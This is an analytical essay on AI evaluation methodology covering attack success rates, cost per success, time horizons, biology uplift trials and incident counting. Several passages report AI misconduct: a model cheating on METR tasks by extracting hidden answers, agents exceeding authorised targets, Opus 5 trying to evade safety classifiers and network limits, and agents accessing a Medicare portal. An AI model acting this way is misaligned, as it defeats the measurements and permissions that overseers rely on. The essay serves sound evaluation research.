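A scorer that is equally accurate on two equally vulnerable models can still produce different attack success rates for them. Suppose half of attacks succeed against each model, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. On one model's responses, it catches 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, giving an observed rate of 60%. On the other's, it catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, giving 46%. This could happen if one model has an unusual way of refusing that the scorer mistakes for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a scorer's accuracy separately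 for each model.

Two metrics with the same name may not even be attempts to measure the same thing. In Solanke's catalogue, a "safety score" can mean:

- how often a model avoids leaking forbidden information (NESSiE)
- an equally weighted score for safety that takes account of the individual user (CASTLE)
- a weighted score for medical safety (MedSafetyBench).

Refusal metrics vary just as much. One benchmark counts refusals of harmful requests, another counts refusals of harmless ones, and a third gives credit for declining to answer when the model is uncertain, so a high refusal rate can be good or bad depending on the benchmark. Some attack-success metrics count every successful jailbreak, while others count only distinct strategies. Solanke did not calculate how often such conflicts occur, so the catalogue is good evidence that the problem exists but weaker evidence of how common it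 is.

Readers also couldn't rank Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models on resistance to prompt injection from what the companies had published. VentureBeat compared the companies' documents. Anthropic gave results for Opus 4.8 on four kinds of use, with some tests covering 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks in one kind of use. Google had published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

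### Composite scores

The weights in a composite score can decide which model ranks first. In an invented example, Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 85% and answers 90%. If both abilities count equally, B wins by 87.5 to 82.5. If refusing harmful requests counts for 80% of the score, A wins by 90 to 86. The ranking flips when the weight on harmful requests passes two-thirds.

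Real rankings can be just as sensitive to weighting. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 65.4% across five areas of business with roughly equal numbers of tasks. Claude Opus 5 led in four areas but scored only 50% on travel bookings, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4. Raising the weight on bookings from about a fifth to just over a quarter, and dividing the rest equally among the other four areas, would put GPT-5.4 ahead.

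A weighted average also lets a good result offset a dangerous one. For example, a model could score well enough on refusing to write insults to make up for its willingness to help with a bioweapon. Some benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue don't use simple averaging. One approach is to rank models on the most important criterion and use the others only to break ties.

Ulurmak and Kurban prefer to report a model's capabilities, its robustness and its developer's openness separately. This seems right for most published evaluations, because readers with different concerns will weight these results differently. A combined score is easier to defend when someone has to make a single decision and can justify the weights in advance.

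### Detecting change between versions

Output measures work best for checking whether a new version of a model differs from the old one. The developer can save the tasks, settings and scorer and run the same test again, which takes little work if the scoring is automatic. An odd mix of prompts or a lenient scorer also matters less in this comparison, because it usually affects both versions similarly.

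Milletarì and Kundu compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training. On 104 banking-support tasks, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Each rate had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 3 percentage points, but the standard error on the 14.5-point gap was only 1.2 points because both versions had attempted the same tasks. Across all five business areas, the improvement was no longer statistically significant when the model needed to succeed only once in five attempts. The training had mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time.

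Developers use safety tests in the same way. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer work. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a similar comparison, in which the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Improvements like these are good evidence that the new model handles the tested attacks better, unless the developer has trained it on the test material.

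Comparing failure rates can show that a new model is safer than an earlier one, but it is weaker evidence of how safe the new model is in absolute terms. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised targets when they face a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of trials. Even 20 independent trials of each model would be enough to show a real improvement, but no violations in 20 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 14%.

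## What can time, cost and effort show?

Efficiency measures show how much time, money or effort each success takes, which a success rate leaves out. An agent that completes 40% of its attacks for a few dollars each could be a bigger worry than one that completes 60% for a few thousand dollars each, because many more people could afford to use it.

### Cost per success

The basic formula counts the attempts that failed as well as those that worked:

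cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

On average, a hypothetical agent that succeeds 40% of the time at $5 an attempt costs $12.50 per success, while one that succeeds 60% of the time at $30 an attempt costs $50 per success. The first agent produces four times as many successes for the same money, despite its lower success rate.

METR pays human programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its test tasks, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). At that wage, the first agent is cheaper than a person on tasks that take the person more than 15 minutes, and the second only on tasks that take more than an hour.

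An average like this can hide large differences between tasks. If the first agent always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, a solution costs $5 for some tasks, and the agent can't solve the others at any price.

The formula also assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond the attempt itself. In a real attack, a failure might use up a stolen password or lead the police to the attacker. If each failure costs an extra amount L, the formula becomes:

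cost per success = (cost per attempt + L × failure rate) ÷ success rate

The first agent fails 1.5 times for every success, and the second only about 0.67 times. If L, the cost of each failure, is $45, both agents cost $80 per success. If L is higher, the second agent is cheaper. The break-even point is also $45 if the extra expense is instead for checking whether each attempt worked. A hacker often knows quickly whether a break-in has succeeded, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might wait weeks to find out.

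Detection can also stop an attacker from trying again. Suppose defenders notice half of all failed attempts and permanently lock the attacker out when they do. The chance of eventually getting in is then p ÷ (p + 0.5 × (1 − p)), where p is the success rate per attempt. This is 57% for the first agent and 75% for the second. If defenders never noticed a failed attempt, both agents would eventually get in, and the cheap one would be the better choice.

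Most current tests resemble attacks on an undefended target. AISI's simulated networks carry no penalty for setting off alarms. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a similar caveat from METR, that few of its longer tasks require efficient use of a limited resource and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. Cost per success on such tests is a reasonable guide to attacks that someone can repeat unnoticed, but it probably makes cheap, unreliable agents look more useful against a well-defended target than they would be.

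### Scores at different budgets

The cost of a success also depends on how much the tester lets the agent spend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats the computing budget as part of the measurement, along with the benchmark version, the prompting set-up and the scorer.

A budget curve plots the score against the amount spent. Readers can compare models' scores at a fixed budget, or compare the compute or money each model needs to reach a fixed score. In an invented example, Model A solves 30% of tasks on a $1 budget and 40% on a $100 budget, while Model B solves 10% and 60% on the same budgets. Model A is the greater worry if the likely attacker is a teenager with little money, and Model B is if it is a criminal group. A tester who used only one of the two budgets would not see that the models' ranking reverses.

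Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score can still show improvement once models get close to 100% on a test, because the cost of reaching, say, 90% can keep falling after scores have stopped rising. But if a model never reaches the chosen score, the tester can only report that the cost is higher than the largest budget tried.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, 68 problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows how expensive each solution can be. With a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, at a cost of at most $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. Across all attempts, Astra reportedly solved 5 for over $220,000, an average of more than $44,000 per solution. If that total includes the first run, the three extra solutions cost more than $66,000 each.

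The share solved is therefore 3% or 7%, depending on the spending. Neither figure shows what Astra would do with ten times the money. A limit of $300 is also small by some users' standards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026. Any claim that a model can't do something dangerous should include the budget at which the testers stopped.

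### How long does a cost argument last?

The same capability tends to get cheaper over time. If a developer concedes that its model can carry out an attack but argues that the attack is too expensive to attract criminals, that argument may hold on the day of release but fail later.

In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 today and the developer would start to worry at $100. If its cost fell at that rate, a safety argument based on the attack being too expensive would hold for between two and three years.

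In August 2026, Zhu disputed Gundlach and colleagues' account of price trends, so a developer would be unwise to rely on a single rate of decline. The same argument would last just over four years if prices fell by a factor of 3 a year, but almost seven if they only halved each year.

The cost of running the newest model on a hard test can rise over time, because newer models may use many more tokens, while the cost of getting last year's result can fall. The falling cost is what matters for a cost-based safety argument, since an attacker needs only a model that is good enough.

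Benchmark price trends are also an imperfect guide to the price of an attack. A single model release could cut the cost of a particular kind of hacking much faster than the average, and some costs, such as laboratory equipment, may hardly fall at all. The developer could reduce much of this error by remeasuring the cost of the attack itself whenever a cheaper model of similar ability comes out.

### Hours needed to defeat a safeguard

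An attack success rate measures how often a fixed procedure works, but a determined attacker will change the procedure when it fails. Measuring the hours of expert work needed to get past a safeguard accounts for this. If a team of testers works for 200 hours and finds four separate ways through, they took an average of 50 hours to find each one.

If the team finds nothing, the result is a lower limit on the average time to a breakthrough. If breakthroughs arrive at random and at a steady rate, 200 hours without one would rule out an average of less than about 67 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is the rule of thumb for failure rates, with hours in place of trials. SecureBio had four days with Astra. One tester working eight hours a day for that long could establish a lower limit of only about 11 hours.

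The hours needed to beat a safeguard also depend on who is testing it. A specialist who has beaten similar safeguards may need an afternoon, while a newcomer may never manage it. AI help may also reduce the hours a tester needs. When a developer compares an old safeguard with a new one, it should ideally use testers of similar skill and vary which version they attack first, because testers learn as they go.

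The biggest weakness of expert hours as a metric is that they measure how long it takes to discover a method, not how long it takes to use it. A jailbreak that took 50 hours to find might take a stranger five minutes to copy from a forum. Expert hours are therefore most informative about safeguards whose developer can quickly spot and block new methods. If patches take months, the effort required for the first discovery offers much less protection.

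### How the time horizon works

The time horizon also uses human effort, but to grade the difficulty of tasks. The version that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
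2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, within a token and time limit.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half.

The curve is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Its formula is:

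chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives one half.

METR's January 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was 320 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length (a slope of about 1.44 in METR's formula, which uses natural logarithms). An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39 halvings below 320 minutes, which is 320 ÷ 2^1.39, or about 122 minutes. On the same curve, the agent would succeed 27% of the time on 640-minute tasks.

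A model's success rate can fall gradually as tasks get longer, which leaves a wide gap between its 50% and 80% time horizons. METR's figures from March 2026 give Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Someone who heard only the first number could easily overestimate what the model can do reliably.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects to the whole metric because a 50% success threshold doesn't show whether a model performs reliably. On the illustrative curve, the 99% horizon would be 13 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be highly sensitive to any broken ones. Marcus's objection matters less for an attacker who can retry unnoticed.

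An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't show how long an agent can work alone, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

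Token limits affect time horizons as they affect other scores. For example, AISI's cyber horizon grew about sevenfold when AISI raised the cap. Stopping a model from writing out its reasoning before it answers is an even tighter restriction. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon under that restriction at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and it can't be compared directly with METR's horizons, which come from different tasks.

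### How analysts' choices move the horizon

In January 2026, a main author of the original time-horizon paper wrote for METR that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five months later was the most striking example of this imprecision.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The table gives METR's estimates under three ways of scoring the runs in which the model cheated.

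| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate a model that was able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs avoids both problems but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

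#### The shape of the curve

Even when a model doesn't cheat, the fitted curve can give it a shorter time horizon after its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A few failures on very short tasks can increase the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Few tasks in the January 2026 version are long enough to correct this, since none takes a person more than about 30 hours.

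In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its software that had inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. The software had included a term that penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%, and some would double the same models' 80% horizons.

#### The choice of tasks

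METR thinks the selection of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. When it excluded the tasks whose details are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects the model is just very good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, but Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could move it to 8 or 20 hours. The published interval at the time was 5 to 66 hours.

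Revising the tasks can also change the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Costa compared seven models measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Analysts therefore can't convert old results to the new scale by multiplying them all by a constant.

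#### The human times

The human times are weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 version that METR thinks would take a person 8 hours or more, only 5 have measured human times. The remaining 26 have estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. (Measuring is expensive: at $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000.)

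Errors in the human completion times could push the horizon either way. METR's rough correction for random error would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%. But METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so a task that many people failed can look shorter than it should. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

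Doubling times changed much less in this reanalysis, by under 10% in every variation. An error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor raises every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, which could affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how the difficulty of tasks for AI relates to the time they take humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

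The time horizon is a better guide to whether models are improving quickly than to whether a given model has passed a specific limit. For example, a rule that required new safeguards at a horizon of 10 hours would have applied to Opus 4.6 under METR's main method, but not under several reasonable alternatives.

#### Longer and messier tasks

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need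 judgement than on coding.

Longer tasks would add data where the curve has least, but they wouldn't solve a problem that Lee raises. In work lasting weeks or months, goals change along the way and people may disagree about whether the result is any good, so human hours are a poor guide to difficulty and a program can't easily score the outcome. METR's new tasks included one of this kind, in which models had to design AI evaluations. The METR researchers who scored the designs judged none of them useful.

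## Can the harm itself be measured?

The two main ways to get closer to measuring whether people end up causing more harm are uplift trials and records of harmful incidents in real use. Test scores only show what a model can do, and cost figures only show how cheaply it can do it.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory biology. The researchers ran it with Active Site, a research organisation, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

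The people in a trial should resemble the people in the threat model. Hong and colleagues wanted to study novices, so they recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than the average member of the public.

The control group's tools determine what the trial measures. The 76 people in this control group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and online forums, though they couldn't post questions. The 77 people in the AI group could use all of these and the chatbots, so the trial measured what AI adds to the internet. Anthropic has also used the internet as the baseline in its own trials because it is the easiest alternative to get. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's laptops and network. Four control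 participants still admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable. If participants could choose, the more able or motivated ones might all pick the chatbots. An independent statistician made the assignments using a public source of random numbers, so outsiders could check that nobody had interfered. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who tested their samples did not.

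The researchers also have to decide which models to provide and whether to leave the safeguards on. The AI group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the study tested the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards. Both groups had four hours of training in using chatbots before the assignment.

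The primary endpoint is the result that researchers name in advance as the main test, so that they can't choose the most striking result afterwards. In this trial, it was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers made the criterion for success at virus production less strict after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

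In the main analysis, Hong and colleagues included everyone they had assigned to a group and treated the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Excluding these people could have made the groups less comparable, since having a chatbot might affect who gives up.

### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

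The AI group did better on most individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, and the equivalent probability was 2.5%. This is some evidence that the chatbots helped, but cell culture was one of several tasks the researchers compared.

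Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which wasn't part of the original plan. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range.) For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates use more of the data than the primary endpoint does, but they also depend on more assumptions.

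A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each of 21 steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend. That is a reasonable description of partial progress, but 21 out of 22 is less conclusive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A few strong participants can therefore put their group ahead at many steps.

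Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

### What the result means for 2026 models

This trial does not show that current models are safe. Even for the models it tested, the result is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved so much harder that the trial had only a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

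Newer models also give better advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill.

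But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 41% of the people who could have succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided the chatbots' mistakes may also have been better at the practical work.

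According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect, though better advice on one task might just mean that more people get stuck on the next.

The trial doesn't show that 2026 models are dangerous either. Almost everyone failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, and the trial provides no evidence on how much AI would help with it.

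### Written plans and smaller trials

Most trials of AI and biological weapons have asked people to write a plan instead of carrying one out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring bioweapons, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for its later Mythos Preview model, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

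Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer example. Reflection, an AI company, asked 20 novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used its Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people.

Reflection's choice of comparison also limits the trial, which measures only how much risk Beam adds if attackers already have Kimi K3. If both models were equally dangerous, the trial would show no difference, even if either would help an attacker far more than the internet does. The comparison is a sensible way to decide whether one more release matters, but if each developer compares its model with the last one released, they could all report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps rising.

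AI seems to help novices much more with computer-based tasks than with physical ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts the laboratory trial with another 2026 study, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. A trial that stops at a written plan may therefore overestimate how much AI helps a novice make anything. Its estimate could be more accurate for an attacker who already has laboratory skills or can pay someone who does.

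No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public, but Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

#### Watching what people do

Small trials can still be informative if the researchers watch closely. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a kind of work none of them had experience with. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, the group using it would still have at least three of the four successes about 26% of the time.

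Romero-Severson and colleagues think people vary too much for significance tests to be the right goal in such studies. They would rather record in detail what participants do at each stage, which can reveal problems that a success rate would not. While preparing their own trial, for example, they saw that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version they used in the trial didn't seem to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

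Close observation is a good way to find out how AI helps or hinders people, and where a safeguard might interrupt an attacker. It is less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a developer needs to estimate the size of the effect. Observers can also affect the result. In this trial, experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the internet group look more capable than it was.

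Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, since uplift can't be detected if the control group succeeds anyway. But this risks making the tasks too hard, as in the larger trial, where hardly anyone completed them with AI either. They also suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt separately, which would help because someone who failed the second segment would still provide evidence about the third.

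### How strong should the evidence be?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), from May, sets out 33 guidelines for trials like these. They fall under five principles:

- The outcome should reflect the ability of interest (construct validity).
- The AI model, rather than something else, should have caused the difference between groups (internal validity).
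- Researchers should specify which people, tasks and models the result applies to (external validity).
- The statistics should support the conclusion (statistical conclusion validity).
- Others should be able to see what the researchers did and repeat the analysis (transparency).

Under the second principle, the guidelines recommend keeping the same version of a model throughout a trial. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, roughly two weeks and a few days before the trial ended. Adding the new models made the trial more realistic, since an attacker would also switch to a better model, but made it harder to say which models the result describes.

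*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to measure "harmful capability uplift". It recommends comparing people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. The AI-only condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answers. This condition suits written plans and computer tasks better than laboratory work, which a chatbot can't do alone.

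Their main metric is a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 5 means that people succeed five times as often with AI as without it. That could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 15% to 75%, so reports should always give both success rates with the ratio. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model lets people do something they couldn't do before. That inference is risky in a small trial, because even if novices without AI have a true success rate of 6.6%, a control group of ten will have no successes about half the time.

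Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence needs to be. The May guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the usual 0.05 because they think missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The cell culture result for people who attended nearly every session has a p-value of 0.025, so it meets the 0.05 threshold but not the 0.005 one. The 0.05 threshold seems better for deciding whether to add a safeguard that can later be removed, while the 0.005 threshold is better for establishing as a scientific finding that AI helps novices.

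Vaccaro and colleagues also want developers to stop treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want developers to say in advance how much uplift would be worrying, such as a ratio of 5, and then test whether the data rule it out. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval for the core tasks was 2.62, so their trial could rule out a fivefold uplift for those novices and models, but not a twofold one.

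### Are trials too slow?

The strongest practical objection to uplift trials is that their results are outdated by the time anyone can use them. One of the researchers who ran the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Developers usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial alone took eight weeks, and its results came out about six months after it ended.

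METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from release decisions, and using them to check whether quicker tests are informative. Researchers could also run a continuous trial, recruiting new people as new models appear. If a trial found a problem, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model it had already released. This works only if the decision to release is reversible. A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has a much stronger reason to wait for results before it does.

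Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on trials of older models. Developers would then need a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was too high. This would save a lot of time, but it needs many comparable trials, and the existing ones use different tasks, participants and comparisons. Benchmarks were also a poor guide to the results of the 2025 laboratory trial. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in that trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

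Developers can also save trials for the models that most need them. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable as long as the more capable model has been through a relevant trial.

Even with these replies, a trial is too slow to inform a decision about a release planned for next week. Trials can still help check whether the faster tests can be trusted, and even an old result can be useful for that. The 2025 trial, for example, estimated what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

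### Counting incidents

Incident records come from real use, so they avoid the problem of artificial tasks. While monitoring internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to complete users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own.

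An incident rate depends on what counts as one incident. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, involving hundreds of OpenAI agents, could count as one incident or as hundreds. The rate also depends on exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. If incidents double while use triples, the rate falls by a third, although more people may have been harmed. Completions are a convenient unit of exposure, but a completion that edits one sentence has far fewer opportunities for harm than one in which an agent controls a computer.

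A count also treats minor and serious incidents alike unless it records severity. If a company had 100 trivial incidents last year, then 50 trivial ones and a major data theft this year, it could report that incidents had fallen by almost half. Reporting each level of severity separately avoids this.

Attributing harm to AI is difficult for two reasons. Investigators may not know whether an attacker used AI at all, since a phishing email doesn't necessarily show who or what wrote it. Even if they know the attacker used AI, the attack might have succeeded without it. An incident that an AI agent causes by itself is usually easier to attribute, provided its developer keeps good logs.

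#### Detection

Nobody can record an incident that nobody notices. In invented figures, suppose that a company's models cause 100 incidents every year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share detected | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

The number of recorded incidents has doubled, but the models are no more dangerous than before. If the company had reduced the true number of incidents to 60 in the second year, it would have recorded 24, and its models would still have appeared to be getting worse. A company that halved its monitoring could make its models appear to be getting safer when they were not.

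Delays in detection also distort trends. OpenAI's agents reportedly accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government was not told until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. A count of incidents for April to June, published in July, would have missed it. Counting it by the date of discovery would have moved it into the following quarter. A good record includes the dates of both the incident and its discovery, and its compilers revise earlier totals when they learn of old incidents.

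Companies can estimate how many incidents they miss by planting harmless fake ones and counting how many the monitoring catches, or by comparing two independent sources. Suppose automated monitoring detects 40 incidents, staff report 30, and 12 appear in both. Monitoring caught 12 of the 30 that staff reported, or 40%, so its 40 incidents are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 100. If both sources tend to pick up the same obvious incidents, the true total is higher. Without such an estimate, a change in the number of recorded incidents is very hard to interpret.

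### Near misses and intermediate outcomes

The harms that frontier safety policies are most concerned with are too rare to measure by counting them. Suppose a type of catastrophe happens once every 50 years on average. There is a 90% chance that it won't happen in any given five years. If a new model made it five times as likely, there would still be a 61% chance of five years without one, so waiting for catastrophes would be a very poor way to detect the change, even leaving aside the harm they cause.

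A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because a safeguard worked, someone intervened or the conditions weren't right. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, one catastrophe every 50 years corresponds to 20 near misses a year. A fivefold increase would raise that to 100, which a company with stable monitoring would notice within months.

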